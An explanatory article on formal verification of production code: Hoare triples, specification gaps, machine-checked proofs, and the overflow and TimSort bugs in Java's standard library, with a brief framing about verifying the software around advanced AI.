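# What formal verification of production code teaches about verifying the software around advanced AI

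## What does it mean to prove that a program is correct?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers every input within the specification, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody ran. In modern practice, a computer checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the verified systems, and attributes the method's rarity elsewhere to the labour and training it requires. The code around advanced AI is a newer candidate. It includes training software, the sandboxes that confine AI agents, and the permission checks and logs people use to supervise them. These are all ordinary programs, so a proof about them works the same way as a proof about a sorting routine.

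The idea of proving a program correct is nearly as old as the computer. Leroy (2021), in *Program logics, first lecture*, begins its history with Alan Turing's 1949 paper *Checking a large routine*, followed by the work of Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Programmers still use a version of Hoare's notation.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what a program must do or must never do. For a single piece of code it usually has two parts. The precondition is what must hold before the code runs, and the postcondition is what the code then guarantees when it ends. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, joined both to the code in one formula, which people now write {P} code {Q}. It means that if P is true when the code starts, Q is true when the code finishes. A very small one:

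```
{ x ≥ 0 }
x := x + 1
{ x ≥ 1 }
```

The middle line adds one to x. To apply Hoare's rule for assignments, we work backwards from the postcondition, replacing x with x + 1, and check that the result follows from the precondition. Here the substitution gives x + 1 ≥ 1, which is equivalent to the precondition, x ≥ 0. This completes the proof without testing x = 0, x = 1 and so on.

*The Java Verification Tool KeY* (Beckert, Bubel and colleagues, 2025) compares the precondition and postcondition to a legal contract. Whoever calls the code must ensure that the precondition holds, and whoever wrote the code must then ensure that the postcondition holds. When one routine calls another, the proof can use the called routine's contract instead of its code, so people can verify a large program one routine at a time.

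Loops are harder, because the number of passes depends on the input and a proof can't check them one by one. The proof instead uses an invariant, a condition that is true before and after every pass. Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The program starts with r = x and q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y·q. For 17 divided by 5, the values of (r, q) are (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is 17 every time. The invariant is true at the start, and any pass that begins with it true also ends with it true, so it must be true when the loop stops. At that point r is also less than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

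If y is 0, this loop never stops, but the triple is still true because it applies only to runs that finish, a limit that Hoare pointed out. Proving that a loop ends also requires a variant, a whole number that shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. In the division example, r is such a number, provided y is positive.

### What a specification of sorting must contain

*Sort*, a chapter in the *Software Foundations* textbook series for the proof assistant Rocq, defines a sorting algorithm as a function whose output, for every list, is in order and is a permutation of the input. A permutation has the same elements, each the same number of times.

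The specification for a sorting program must require both that the output is in order and that it is a permutation of the input. If it required only order, a program that always returns the empty list would meet it, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, and a proof checker would rightly accept the proof. The permutation requirement is also too weak by itself, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Even with both requirements, slightly weakening the second would let a wrong program pass. If the input and output only had to contain the same values, without counting repeats, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

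Nobody can prove that a specification is the right one, as the same chapter says, because it has to match what somebody informally wants. One way to test it is to state the property in two different forms and prove them equivalent. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) describes another, which is to pick a small input and try to prove, from the specification alone, what the output has to be. For a sorting routine given 3, 1, 2, the specification should be enough to prove that the result is 1, 2, 3. If it required only that the output be in order, the proof would fail, because the empty list is also in order.

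Swamy and Lahiri had AI agents write tests of this kind for AutoCLRS, a collection of verified textbook algorithms that agents had also written. Eight of the 52 algorithms had gaps in their specifications. One was the hash table, a structure for storing and looking up keys. Its postcondition specified exactly what a successful insertion does and guaranteed that a failed one left the table unchanged, but it did not specify when an insertion may fail. A program that refused every insertion, even when the table was half empty, would have satisfied it, just as the empty-list program satisfied its own specification. The agents repaired the gaps, with some criticism from Swamy and Lahiri, who caution that the tests are small and may have missed gaps in the other 44 algorithms.

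### How a machine checks a proof

Hoare wrote his proofs by hand and called them "excessively tedious". In a mechanized proof, a computer program checks every step, and there are several ways to produce one.

KeY, described by Beckert and colleagues, is a tool for proving Java programs correct. The programmer writes the contract as comments in the source code, and KeY then executes the code symbolically, with letters in place of values. Where an ordinary run might have x = 7, KeY assumes only what the precondition guarantees about x. At an "if", it follows both branches and records what must be true of x for a run to reach each one. At the end of every path, it has to derive the postcondition. It uses invariants to reason about loops and contracts to reason about calls. Much of this is automatic, and a person steps in where KeY gets stuck.

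Other tools work backwards from the postcondition, as in the x + 1 example, until only logical formulas remain. Beckert and colleagues object that these formulas grow large and are hard to read when a proof fails, whereas a stuck symbolic execution at least shows a path through the code. But the formulas can go straight to an SMT solver, such as Z3, which searches for values that would make a formula false. If the solver shows that there are none, the formula holds for all values. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. It may also give up. *Jessie Plugin Tutorial* (Marché and Moy, 2010), a guide to verifying C programs, starts with a one-line function that returns the larger of two integers. One automatic prover, Simplify, proved only one of the function's two formulas, while another, Alt-Ergo, proved both.

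In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, someone writes the proof with whatever automation the assistant offers. The assistant translates the result into a minimal core language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether it is valid. The guide *What is the kernel?* explains that Lean keeps the kernel small so that users can work in a rich, complicated system without having to trust most of it. Because the kernel checks every proof, it also doesn't matter who or what wrote it. Kleppmann notes that if a language model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

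Testing, unlike proof, checks only a sample of a program's possible inputs. So does fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs in the hope that one makes it fail. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A proof covers all of them. But a proof is about a mathematical description of the program, while a test runs the actual program on an actual machine. Swamy and Lahiri recall Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of his own code, that "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Binary search shows how errors can arise where the description differs from the machine.

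### Binary search with two kinds of integer

Binary search finds a value, the key, in an array that is already in order. It looks at the middle element, discards the half where the key cannot be, and repeats:

```
low = 0;  high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2        (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < key:  low = mid + 1
    elif a[mid] > key:  high = mid - 1
    else:  return mid
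return -1                         (not found)
```

The precondition is that the array has n elements, at positions 0 to n − 1, in increasing order. The invariant is that low is at least 0, high is at most n − 1, and any position that holds the key lies between low and high. This is true at the start. Inside the loop low ≤ high, so their average, mid, lies between them, and a[mid] is an element of the array. If that element is smaller than the key, so is everything to its left, and moving low to mid + 1 excludes no position that could hold the key. The same argument, mirrored, covers the other branch. The distance high − low shrinks on every pass, so the loop ends. If it ends without finding the key, low has passed high, no position is left, and −1 is the right answer.

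Marché and Moy ran automatic provers on this program. They first set their tool to treat C's integers as mathematical ones, which have no upper limit. Given the bounds on the array and the first part of the invariant, the tool generated seven formulas for memory safety, meaning that the program never reads outside the array. The provers needed one hint, that the average of two numbers lies between them, to prove all seven. Marché and Moy then switched to machine integers, which have a fixed range, and the tool generated ten more formulas stating that the results of the arithmetic stay within that range. The provers proved nine of these. They could not prove the tenth, that low + high does not overflow, because it is false.

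A Java integer has 32 bits and runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A sum above the maximum wraps round to the negative end. A May 2004 report in the bug tracker of OpenJDK (2004), the open-source version of Java, records a crash caused by this. The reporter made an array of 1,100,000,000 bytes, all 0 except the last, which was 1, and searched for 1. Because the 1 was at the end, the search had to keep moving right. After five looks, low was 1,065,625,000, high was still 1,099,999,999, and their sum was 2,165,624,999. That is about 18 million above the maximum, so the machine stored −2,129,342,297 instead. Half of that, rounded down, is −1,064,671,149, which is the array index the program was using when it crashed.

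Joshua Bloch, who wrote the Java routine and was at Google by 2006, made the bug famous. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) recalled Jon Bentley's first algorithms lecture at Carnegie Mellon, where Bentley asked the new doctoral students to write a binary search and then dissected one of their attempts in front of the class. It was broken, as most of them were. Bentley proved his own version correct and tested it in his book *Programming Pearls*, but it also had the overflow bug, which remained there for two decades. Bloch's version had been in Java's library for about nine years before the bug broke someone's program. The overflow needs an array of more than 2^30 elements, a little over a billion, and Bloch remarks that nobody in the 1980s could conceive of one.

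A proof of correctness holds only for the arithmetic it assumes. Bentley's reasoning was sound for mathematical integers, but his program ran on machine integers, which can overflow. Bertrand Meyer points out in Communications of the ACM that Bentley had called the proof "unfinished by some standards" and had asked how one would prove the absence of runtime errors such as word overflow. The first example in this section fails in the same way. In Java, if x is an int equal to 2,147,483,647, then x + 1 is negative, so {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is false.

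In 1969, Hoare listed three things a machine might do on overflow: stop without a result, stay at the largest number, or wrap round. On a toy machine whose only numbers are 0 to 3, the sum 3 + 1 would have no value, be 3, or be 0, respectively. He wrote that a proof may assume any of these, but its conclusions might not hold on a machine that does something else. Current tools leave the choice to the user. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, who exposed a crash in Java's TimSort while trying to verify it, describe three settings in the KeY verifier in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2017). One uses mathematical integers and is fit only for teaching. Another guarantees nothing about the value of an overflowing sum, so a proof usually succeeds only where no overflow can occur. The last models Java's wrap-around faithfully but makes proofs much more laborious. According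 to the Viper Project's *Overflow Checking*, Gobra, a verifier for Go, reports the overflow in binary search once the user adds a line to turn on overflow checking.

One repair is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which never leaves the range and in the example gives 1,082,812,499, the true midpoint. Another is to keep the program and strengthen the precondition to rule out very large arrays, but then every caller has to respect the limit. Bloch's first repair for C relied on another assumption about arithmetic, that an overflowing signed sum has a defined result. The C standard leaves that result undefined, and he corrected the repair in 2008. The documentation of SBV, a Haskell library that passes such questions to an SMT solver, shows the solver proving that the corrected C version is correct for all 32-bit values with 0 ≤ low ≤ high.

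Bloch concluded that a program must be tested as well as proved. That is sound general advice, but this bug supports it poorly, because ordinary test suites were unlikely to find it. Buchholz noted in his regression test for the Java fix that a proper version needs too much memory, and he suggested 25 gigabytes for anyone with a big enough machine. Marché and Moy's provers isolated the bug as soon as the integers were modeled correctly.

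### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that a proof assumes to be correct without proving it. It includes the rules of arithmetic, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the runtime, the operating system, the hardware, and whatever checked the proof. Its size depends partly on the verification method. KeY can pass a goal to an SMT solver, but de Gouw and colleagues note that it accepts the solver's answer unchecked, so the solver must be trusted too. With a proof assistant, its kernel must be trusted instead. Lean's manual classes proofs from unaligned AI as high-risk. For high-risk cases, a separate tool builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox and rechecks it outside. The user still has to trust the sandbox and must have stated the right theorem. Hoare looked forward to proofs that covered the program, its compiler and its hardware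 together, which would leave only the electronics in doubt. When a proof covers less than that, a fault in an unproved layer can make verified software fail even though the proof contains no mistake.

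## How did a proof attempt expose a bug in Java's sorting routine?

Java's library sorts arrays of objects with TimSort, an algorithm that Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002. Java and Android later adopted it, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of computers, phones and cloud services use it. Their group had already verified two simpler Java routines, counting sort and radix sort, with the KeY tool. They chose TimSort as a harder challenge because it was complicated and very widely used. They set out to prove that its output is in order and is a permutation of the input, but they couldn't, because the code had a bug that could crash the program. The Python original had the same bug.

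### Runs and the stack that holds them

TimSort takes advantage of any order the data already has. It reads the array from left to right and divides it into runs, stretches that already rise or fall. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that begins 12, 10, 7, 5, 7, 10, 14, 25, 36, 3, 5. The first four numbers fall, so they form a run, which TimSort reverses. The next five rise and form another run, and the 3 starts a new one. If a run is too short, TimSort uses insertion sort to extend it to a minimum length, which is at least 16 in Java. In the end it merges neighbouring runs until only one is left.

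Merges work best between runs of similar length, so TimSort doesn't merge every run as soon as it finds it. It puts the run's length on top of a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end, and merges only when the lengths near the top get out of proportion. The intended invariant is that each run on the stack is longer than the run above it and longer than the two runs above it combined. The stack 120, 80, 25, 20, written from bottom to top, satisfies this because 120 is more than 80 + 25, 80 is more than 25 + 20, and 25 is more than 20.

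A method called mergeCollapse is supposed to restore the invariant each time a new run arrives. Slightly simplified, the original version was:

```
while the stack holds more than one run:
    n = stackSize - 2
    if n > 0 and runLen[n-1] <= runLen[n] + runLen[n+1]:
        if runLen[n-1] < runLen[n+1]:  n = n - 1
        merge runs n and n+1
    elif runLen[n] <= runLen[n+1]:
        merge runs n and n+1
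    else:  stop
```

The array runLen holds the run lengths, and n starts as the position of the second run from the top. If the third run from the top is too short, the code merges the second run with its shorter neighbour. Otherwise, if the top run is at least as long as the one beneath it, the code merges those two. It stops when neither condition holds, and a comment there in the Java source reads "Invariant is established".

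### A stack that breaks the invariant

The comment is wrong, and de Gouw and colleagues show why with five numbers. Suppose that the stack holds 120, 80, 25, 20 and a run of length 30 arrives:

```
120  80  25  20  30     25 <= 20 + 30 and 25 < 30, so merge 25 and 20
120  80  45  30         80 > 45 + 30 and 45 > 30, so stop
```

The code has checked 80, 45 and 30, which are fine, but it didn't recheck the 120 because that run was fourth from the top. Before the merge, the two runs above the 120 were 80 and 25, which add up to 105. The merge turned the 25 into a 45, so the two runs now add up to 125, which is more than 120.

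The same thing can happen with any stack A, B, C, D when a new run E is longer than C. The code merges C and D, which leaves A, B, C + D, E. It then compares B with the two runs above it, but never compares A with B + C + D.

### From a broken invariant to a crash

Auger and colleagues note that this version of TimSort still sorted arrays despite the broken invariant. The danger was in the memory for the stack, because Java sets aside a fixed number of slots for run lengths before sorting starts, and the choice of that number assumes the invariant holds.

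The calculation looks for the shortest runs that could fill the stack. The top run may have only one element, because it may be the last scrap of the array. The run below it has at least 16, the minimum length. The next must be longer than 16, so it has at least 17. The one below that must be longer than 16 + 17, so it has at least 34, and the next at least 52. De Gouw and colleagues write these lower bounds as a sequence:

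```
b(0) = 0,   b(1) = 16,   b(i+2) = b(i+1) + b(i) + 1

0, 16, 17, 34, 52, 87, 140, ...
```

The bound for the top run is 0 because the proof requires a number strictly below the run's length. Five runs on the stack therefore need at least 1 + 16 + 17 + 34 + 52 = 120 elements. An array with fewer than 120 elements never needs more than four slots, and the same calculation gives nine slots for fewer than 1,542 elements. Java allocated 5 and 10 slots, one more than necessary in each case.

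For the largest arrays it allocated 40 slots. Filling all 40 would take 2,917,196,496 elements, and a Java array can't have more than 2,147,483,647, so 40 slots would have been enough if the invariant had held. The 2,917,196,496 limit also appears in the later proof in *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (Zhang, Zhao and Sanan, 2018).

A run that breaks the invariant is shorter than this calculation assumes, so more runs fit into the same array. The researchers' bug report, OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*, includes a program that builds such an array from zeros and ones. Each run is a row of zeros with a 1 at the end, and the drop to the next zero starts a new run. The program chooses the lengths so that runs that satisfy the invariant alternate on the stack with runs that break it. De Gouw and colleagues list how many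 slots its arrays need:

| Elements in the array | Slots needed | Slots allocated in early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 21 | 24 |
| 131,072 | 23 | 40 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 |

If the invariant had held, an array of 67,108,864 elements could have had at most 32 runs waiting, but this one had 41. The slots are numbered 0 to 39, so when Java tried to write the 41st length into slot 40, the program stopped with an ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException.

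### Thirteen years of use and a failed repair

*Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, an earlier OpenJDK bug report, describes the same crash at slot 19. At the time, Java allocated 19 slots for medium-sized arrays. The reporter had worked out that mergeCollapse doesn't check the fourth run from the top, and proposed adding that check. The reporter also mentioned allocating more slots, but warned that it is "not easy to prove how much space would suffice". OpenJDK's developers allocated more slots anyway, changing the 19 to 24 and leaving the 40 as it was, and marked the bug as fixed.

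CWI, the Amsterdam research institute where de Gouw worked, describes the bug as known since 2013 but never correctly resolved. The proof attempt therefore wasn't the first discovery of the flaw, but it showed that the official fix had failed and led to a version that people could prove safe from this crash.

Ordinary use had not exposed the fault because the array is still sorted correctly when the invariant is broken, so a test that checks the output will pass. The stack usually doesn't overflow either. The example with 120, 80, 45 and 30 comes from an array of at least 275 elements, for which Java allocates ten slots. It uses only five, and the fifth only until the 30 triggers the merge. After the change to 24, a crash required more than 40 waiting runs of carefully chosen lengths, in an array of tens of millions of objects. Such an array is unlikely to arise by accident, and few test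 suites would build one. Even a test written for this purpose is awkward to run. In 2018, OpenJDK recorded that its own test of TimSort's stack size had started to run out of memory.

The earlier reporter pointed out, though, that an attacker could build such an array on purpose and use it in a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable by crashing or overloading it.

### The goal that KeY could not prove

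De Gouw and colleagues started with the comments in the source code and Peters's informal description of the algorithm, and turned them into contracts that KeY could use. Writing the invariant down precisely was enough to reveal that the code didn't preserve it, which took them an afternoon. They also show that an attempt to verify the original mergeCollapse with KeY leads to the same place. KeY gets stuck on a goal that says, with s for the number of runs on the stack:

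```
runLen[s-3] > runLen[s-2] + runLen[s-1]
and, for every i from 0 to s-5:  runLen[i] > runLen[i+1] + runLen[i+2]
implies
runLen[s-4] > runLen[s-3] + runLen[s-2]
```

The first line is the check the code has just made on the top three runs. The second line covers the older runs, up to the fifth from the top. The conclusion, about the fourth run from the top, doesn't follow from these two lines.

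The stack 120, 80, 45, 30 is a counterexample. Here s is 4, so the first line is 80 > 45 + 30, which is true. The second line is also true because it has no runs to cover. The conclusion is 120 > 80 + 45, which is false.

A prover can fail to close a goal even when the code is correct, because the specification may be too weak or the prover may need help. Even a real counterexample might describe a state that the program never reaches. In this case, the test program crashed Java, which confirmed the bug. De Gouw and colleagues could also work out the repair from the open goal, because the missing fact was a comparison for runLen[s-4]. KeY follows the program's control flow as it builds a proof, so they could see where the comparison belonged.

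### Checking the fourth run

Their repair extends the first "if" with one more condition:

```
if n >= 1 and runLen[n-1] <= runLen[n] + runLen[n+1]
or n >= 2 and runLen[n-2] <= runLen[n-1] + runLen[n]:
```

With this change, the code no longer stops at 120, 80, 45, 30. It detects that the run of 120 is too short and merges 45 with 30, which gives 120, 80, 75. The 120 is still too short, so the code merges 80 with 75. That leaves 120 and 155, and because the first run is shorter than the second, the code merges them into a single run of 275.

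Checking the top four runs is enough because a merge can change only the top two lengths in the resulting stack. The invariant compares each run with the two above it, so a merge can't affect whether the invariant holds for any run below the fourth.

De Gouw and colleagues then proved in KeY that the repaired TimSort always finishes and never throws an exception. To rule out the old crash, they had to show that the stack has a free slot whenever pushRun, the method that writes a new run length onto it, is called. In their version, an array with fewer than 120 elements gets a stack with four slots. If all four were full, those runs would have at least 16 + 17 + 34 + 52 = 119 elements. The new run has at least one more, so the array would need at least 120 elements, which is more than it has. The same sum justified the original number of slots, but now the invariant it relies on has been proved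 to hold.

The first attempt, in 2015, failed to verify mergeLo and mergeHi, the two methods that do the actual merging. Each has nested loops and six statements that break out of them, and KeY ran out of memory before it could follow every path. These methods don't touch the stack of run lengths, so they could not have caused this bug, but they could still have read outside the array or failed in some other way. The researchers extended KeY to combine paths that reach the same statement, and they reported proofs of both methods in the 2017 paper.

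De Gouw and colleagues also found a smaller fault in the binary insertion sort that lengthens short runs. The method sometimes adds 1 to its starting position. If that position is already the largest Java integer, the sum wraps round to a negative number, as in binary search, and the method would then read outside the array. TimSort never passes such a value, so they tightened the method's precondition and left its code unchanged.

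### What the proof left out

The contract that they proved for the whole routine is short:

```
requires:  the array exists, and 0 <= lo <= hi <= its length
ensures:   true
```

The numbers lo and hi mark the part of the array to sort. The postcondition "true" holds in any state, so the contract guarantees only that the routine finishes without an exception. A routine that returned immediately without changing the array would also satisfy it. The methods inside TimSort have much stronger contracts, and the specifications come to about 500 lines, as many as the code. But these contracts mainly cover the stack and staying within the array, and don't require the elements to end up in order.

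De Gouw and colleagues had meant to prove that too, along with stability, meaning that equal elements keep their original order. When they discovered that the invariant didn't hold, they narrowed their goal to proving the absence of exceptions, which was simpler and enough to establish that the repair removed the bug. This was still hard, because the safety of one write in pushRun depends on a property that several other methods have to maintain. In 2017 they wrote that they had not yet resumed work on sortedness and the permutation property.

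Zhang and colleagues also studied the stack, using the proof assistant Isabelle. They translated the Java code into a small programming language defined inside Isabelle, fixed the minimum run length at 16 instead of calculating it, and proved that the repaired mergeCollapse maintains the invariant. They then translated the verified version into C by hand and compared its results with those of the C library's quicksort on random arrays. They, too, left full functional correctness for future work. Other people have proved it for simpler merge sorts, including a slightly modified version of the one in the Haskell compiler GHC, according to *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024).

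The KeY proof also doesn't cover inconsistent comparison functions, such as one that puts a before b, b before c and c before a. TimSort has a branch that can throw an exception when it detects such an inconsistency. De Gouw and colleagues commented out that branch, so their result assumes that the comparison function defines a proper order.

### How the projects responded

Peters himself reported the fault to Python's developers. He gave it low priority in *Bad logic in timsort's merge_collapse* because no existing machine had enough memory to trigger it in Python. Python allocates 85 stack slots, far more than Java, and a comment in Java's source calls that number "too expensive". Peters still wanted the logic repaired and accepted the researchers' suggestion. Peters (2015) argued that a larger stack would have been absurd in Python, and that it is difficult to work out how large the stack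 must be without the intended invariant. The extra comparison adds very little work, because it happens once per merge and merges number only a small fraction of the elements. Peterson added the condition to Python's code in *fix merge_collapse to actually maintain the invariant it purports to*.

Developers of Apache Lucene, a search library with its own Java version of TimSort, opened a ticket to check their code, and de Gouw and colleagues report that it was soon fixed. Android's version was more exposed than most because its developers had not copied Java's change from 19 slots to 24, so an array of 65,536 elements could crash it. They wrote their own fix, which checks the fourth run immediately after the kind of merge that can disturb it. De Gouw and colleagues proved this version correct in the same sense as theirs, with only minor changes to the specifications and proofs.

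OpenJDK was the only project that just allocated more slots. The bug report had offered two options, repairing mergeCollapse or replacing the 40 with 49, and the developer Lev Priima chose 49. One reviewer asked whether Priima had considered restoring the invariant instead. Another, David Holmes, asked where 49 came from and "how do we know this is now 'big enough'?" Priima (2015), in *8072909*, answered that the paper mentioned the number and that a test on an array of 2,147,483,644 elements had passed. The developers put off repairing mergeCollapse. A low-priority ticket, OpenJDK's *(array) Review TimSort implementations*, proposed measuring how the corrected method affects performance and possibly adopting it.

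De Gouw and colleagues disliked this choice even though the number, 49, was their own. It left Java with an algorithm that nobody fully understood, and they did not know how to state a correct invariant for it. They also pointed out that this repair, unlike the change to mergeCollapse, had no machine-checked proof and relied on an analysis on paper.

### The error in the paper analysis

That analysis contained a mistake. Auger and colleagues found it in 2018, while they were studying TimSort's running time. The original paper had argued that two neighbouring runs on the stack can never both break the invariant, which is why its worst case alternates between good and bad runs. Auger and colleagues give a small counterexample, which ignores the minimum run length:

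```
109  83  25  16  8  7         the invariant holds
109  83  25  16  8  7  26     26 arrives and causes three merges
109  83  56  26               109 < 83 + 56
109  83  56  26  2            2 arrives, no merge
109  83  56  26  2  27        27 arrives, merge 26 and 2
109  83  56  28  27           109 < 83 + 56 and 83 < 56 + 28
```

The runs of 109 and 83 are now both too short. The faulty proof assumed that when two runs merge in this situation, the lower one is longer, but here the run of 56 comes from merging a lower run of 25 with an upper run of 31.

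If neighbouring runs can both be too short, the stack can hold more runs than the 2015 analysis allowed. Auger and colleagues crashed the sort with an array that needs 50 slots, one more than Java had. Priima's test could not have ruled this out because it tried only one array, which was not the worst case. Auger and colleagues calculate that Java's version never needs more than 86 slots for any array Java allows. They count three consecutive mistakes about the height of Java's stack.

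The proof in KeY did not depend on the faulty argument, because it covered the repaired algorithm, where the invariant always holds. Auger and colleagues cite the KeY proof in their analysis of the Python version. They add a short conventional proof because the formal one "is not meant to be read by humans".

Carine Pivoteau, one of the four, reported the new crash and urged OpenJDK to change the algorithm this time. OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort* lists the bug as fixed in versions 11.0.1 and 12. The patch under review in June 2018 adds the check on the fourth run, five years after someone first suggested it to OpenJDK. Sandoz (2018), in *RFR*, preferred to write the two lengths in the new sum in the opposite order, which is easier to picture, but Lea (2018), in *RFR*, kept the order to keep the code consistent with the published versions.

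Peters (2018), in *Replace list sorting merge_collapse()?*, called the invariants "uncomfortably subtle" and found it hard to grasp why the repaired code was always correct. Peters suggested switching to a rule from work by Sam Buss and Alexander Knop, under which every run on the stack must be at least twice as long as the one above it. Runs of 200 and 100 could stay on the stack, but runs of 150 and 100 would have to merge. The code can maintain this rule by comparing only the top two runs.

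## What did proofs find in other trusted libraries?

Researchers also used KeY to examine parts of Java's standard library other than TimSort. They proved another of its main sorting routines correct, but found faults in a linked list, a hash map and a class that stores bits, all of which had been in use for years. Like the TimSort bug, most of these faults occur only with very large or very unusual inputs. Their most common cause was 32-bit integer overflow, which was not the cause of the TimSort bug.

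### A list with a negative size

Java's LinkedList stores each item in a node that points to the nodes before and after it. The list can grow until the machine runs out of memory. It keeps the number of nodes in a 32-bit counter called `size`, and each call to `add` increases the counter by one without checking for overflow.

Hiep, Maathuis and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY*, discovered what this leads to while they were turning the documentation into a formal specification. The counter is correct up to 2,147,483,647 items, and the next item makes it wrap round:

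| Items in the list | Value of size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 | none |
| 2,147,483,648 | −2,147,483,648 | get(0) and sort throw exceptions |
| 4,294,967,296 | 0 | contains returns false for the last item |

The exceptions occur because `get` compares the requested position with a negative size, and `sort` tries to create an array of negative length. The failure in the last row is worse because the program gets a wrong answer without warning. The search method also counts positions with a 32-bit integer, so the last item gets the index −1, which Java uses to mean "not found". The nodes are still there and correctly linked, but 22 of the 25 methods in Java's List interface no longer match their documentation. The smaller tests needed 65 gigabytes of memory and the larger ones needed 167.

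The researchers wrote a corrected version that checks the counter, `size`, before adding anything. If the list is full, it throws an exception and leaves the list unchanged. To verify this version, they added a "ghost" variable, which exists only in the proof and holds the sequence of nodes. The sequence's length is a mathematical integer, so it cannot wrap around. The invariant requires this length to equal `size`, so the proof would fail if `size` wrapped around.

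They also had to describe how the nodes are linked and show that no node appears twice. The proof needs the nodes to be distinct because a method that changes one node's links must not accidentally change another's. If the nodes at positions i and j were the same, with i before j, their successors would also be the same, and so on, until the last node was the same as an earlier one. That is impossible, because the last node has no successor and the earlier one does.

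Even so, the first contract for set, which replaces one item, was too weak for anyone using the list, because a version of set that also erased every other item would have satisfied it. The group later fixed this by adding the list's contents to the contracts. They left out methods that take another collection as an argument, such as addAll.

Oracle's security team confirmed the overflow in October 2019, but decided in August 2020 that it was a functional bug, not a security problem. The group then filed two reports in the ordinary bug tracker and got no reply. Kabutz (2025), in *Negative size() in LinkedBlockingDeque*, notes that LinkedList still returns negative sizes. Such bugs can also be found without a proof. Kabutz found a similar overflow in another Java collection by studying the code, and fixed it for Java 26 by changing one variable from 32 to 64 bits. One user worked out the LinkedList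 overflow from the documentation and the code, and suggested to OpenJDK that the list throw an error at the limit.

### Correct code with a false comment

Java sorts objects with TimSort and large arrays of plain numbers with dual-pivot quicksort, unless the numbers are already partly in order. Dual-pivot quicksort picks two elements, called pivots, and moves everything below the smaller pivot to the left and everything above the larger one to the right. It leaves the rest in the middle, then sorts each part the same way.

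In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues found no bug in the sorting routine. They proved that its output is in order and is a permutation of the input, which nobody had proved for Java's TimSort. They also proved that the routine finishes, throws no exception and never overflows. To make the proof manageable, they split a method of about 340 lines into smaller ones and replaced some bit operations with ordinary division.

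They did find a false comment. Before partitioning, the routine samples five elements, and if any of them are equal it uses a single pivot instead of two. A comment on that loop gives its invariant: elements below the pivot are on the left, elements equal to it are in the middle, and elements above it are on the right. In fact, an element equal to the pivot can end up on the right. With a pivot of 5, and far fewer elements than the real routine would need, the result might be:

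```
2 3 | 5 5 | 8 5 9        after partitioning
2 3 | 5 5 | 5 8 9        after sorting the right-hand part
```

The misplaced 5 does no harm. It is the smallest element in its part, so the next round of sorting moves it next to the other fives.

Here the code was right and the comment was wrong, unlike in TimSort, where the code failed to do what the comment described. A failed proof shows only that the two disagree, and a person has to decide which to change. An extra comparison would make the quicksort comment true, but Beckert and colleagues found in an informal test on random arrays that it slowed the sort. Correcting the comment seems the better repair. If it stayed as it was, a programmer might write new code that assumes the right-hand part contains no copy of the pivot.

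LinkedList also had a false comment, that the first node of a non-empty list never contains null, Java's marker for "no object". The list accepts null, so adding null to an empty list makes the comment false. A user reported the error and OpenJDK fixed it. Comments like these are useful starting points for a specification, as they were for TimSort, but they can be false even after years in the source.

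### A hash map that must keep one slot empty

*IdentityHashMap* is a Java class that stores values under keys and treats two keys as the same only if they are the same object in memory. It uses each key to compute a starting slot in an array. If another key is already there, it tries the following slots in turn, wrapping around at the end of the array. A lookup follows the same path and stops when it finds either the key or an empty slot. Without an empty slot, a search for a missing key would never end, so the class depends on the invariant that at least one slot stays empty.

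*Formal Specification and Verification of JDK's Identity Hash Map Implementation* (2023) reports KeY proofs for 15 methods, including lookup and insertion. For remove, the researchers obtained only a bounded proof, which covers maps of up to four entries. They also found three faults in code outside the version they had proved correct.

In an old but widely used release of Java 7, the insertion method `put` filled a slot before checking the map's limit. On a map with one slot left, at more than 500 million entries, `put` filled that slot and then threw an exception. A program that caught the exception and carried on would hang the next time it looked up a missing key. Later releases check the limit before inserting.

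The same release miscalculated how much space to reserve. Given an expected number of entries n, it computed 3n / 2 and treated a negative result as a sign of overflow. This check missed overflows in which the product wrapped far enough round that the result was no longer negative. For n = 1,431,655,765, the product is 4,294,967,295, which a 32-bit integer stores as −1. Java rounds −1 / 2 to 0, so the code reserved the smallest table instead of the largest. The map still worked, but it had to keep growing, and an average test run was about 45% slower. Later versions use a different calculation.

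The remaining fault occurs when Java loads a saved map from a file. The loading code doesn't check that the file leaves a slot empty. An attacker could edit the file to fill that slot, and a program that loaded it would never finish. Proofs about put don't prevent this, because loading builds the map without calling put. The researchers recommend checking the invariant when loading a map.

### One bit at the edge

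BitSet stores a row of bits, numbered from 0, that grows as needed. Its length method returns the position of the highest bit that is set, plus one. If that position is 2,147,483,647, the sum overflows and the length is negative. The method get, which copies a range of bits, then concludes that there is nothing to copy. An OpenJDK bug report gives a short example:

```
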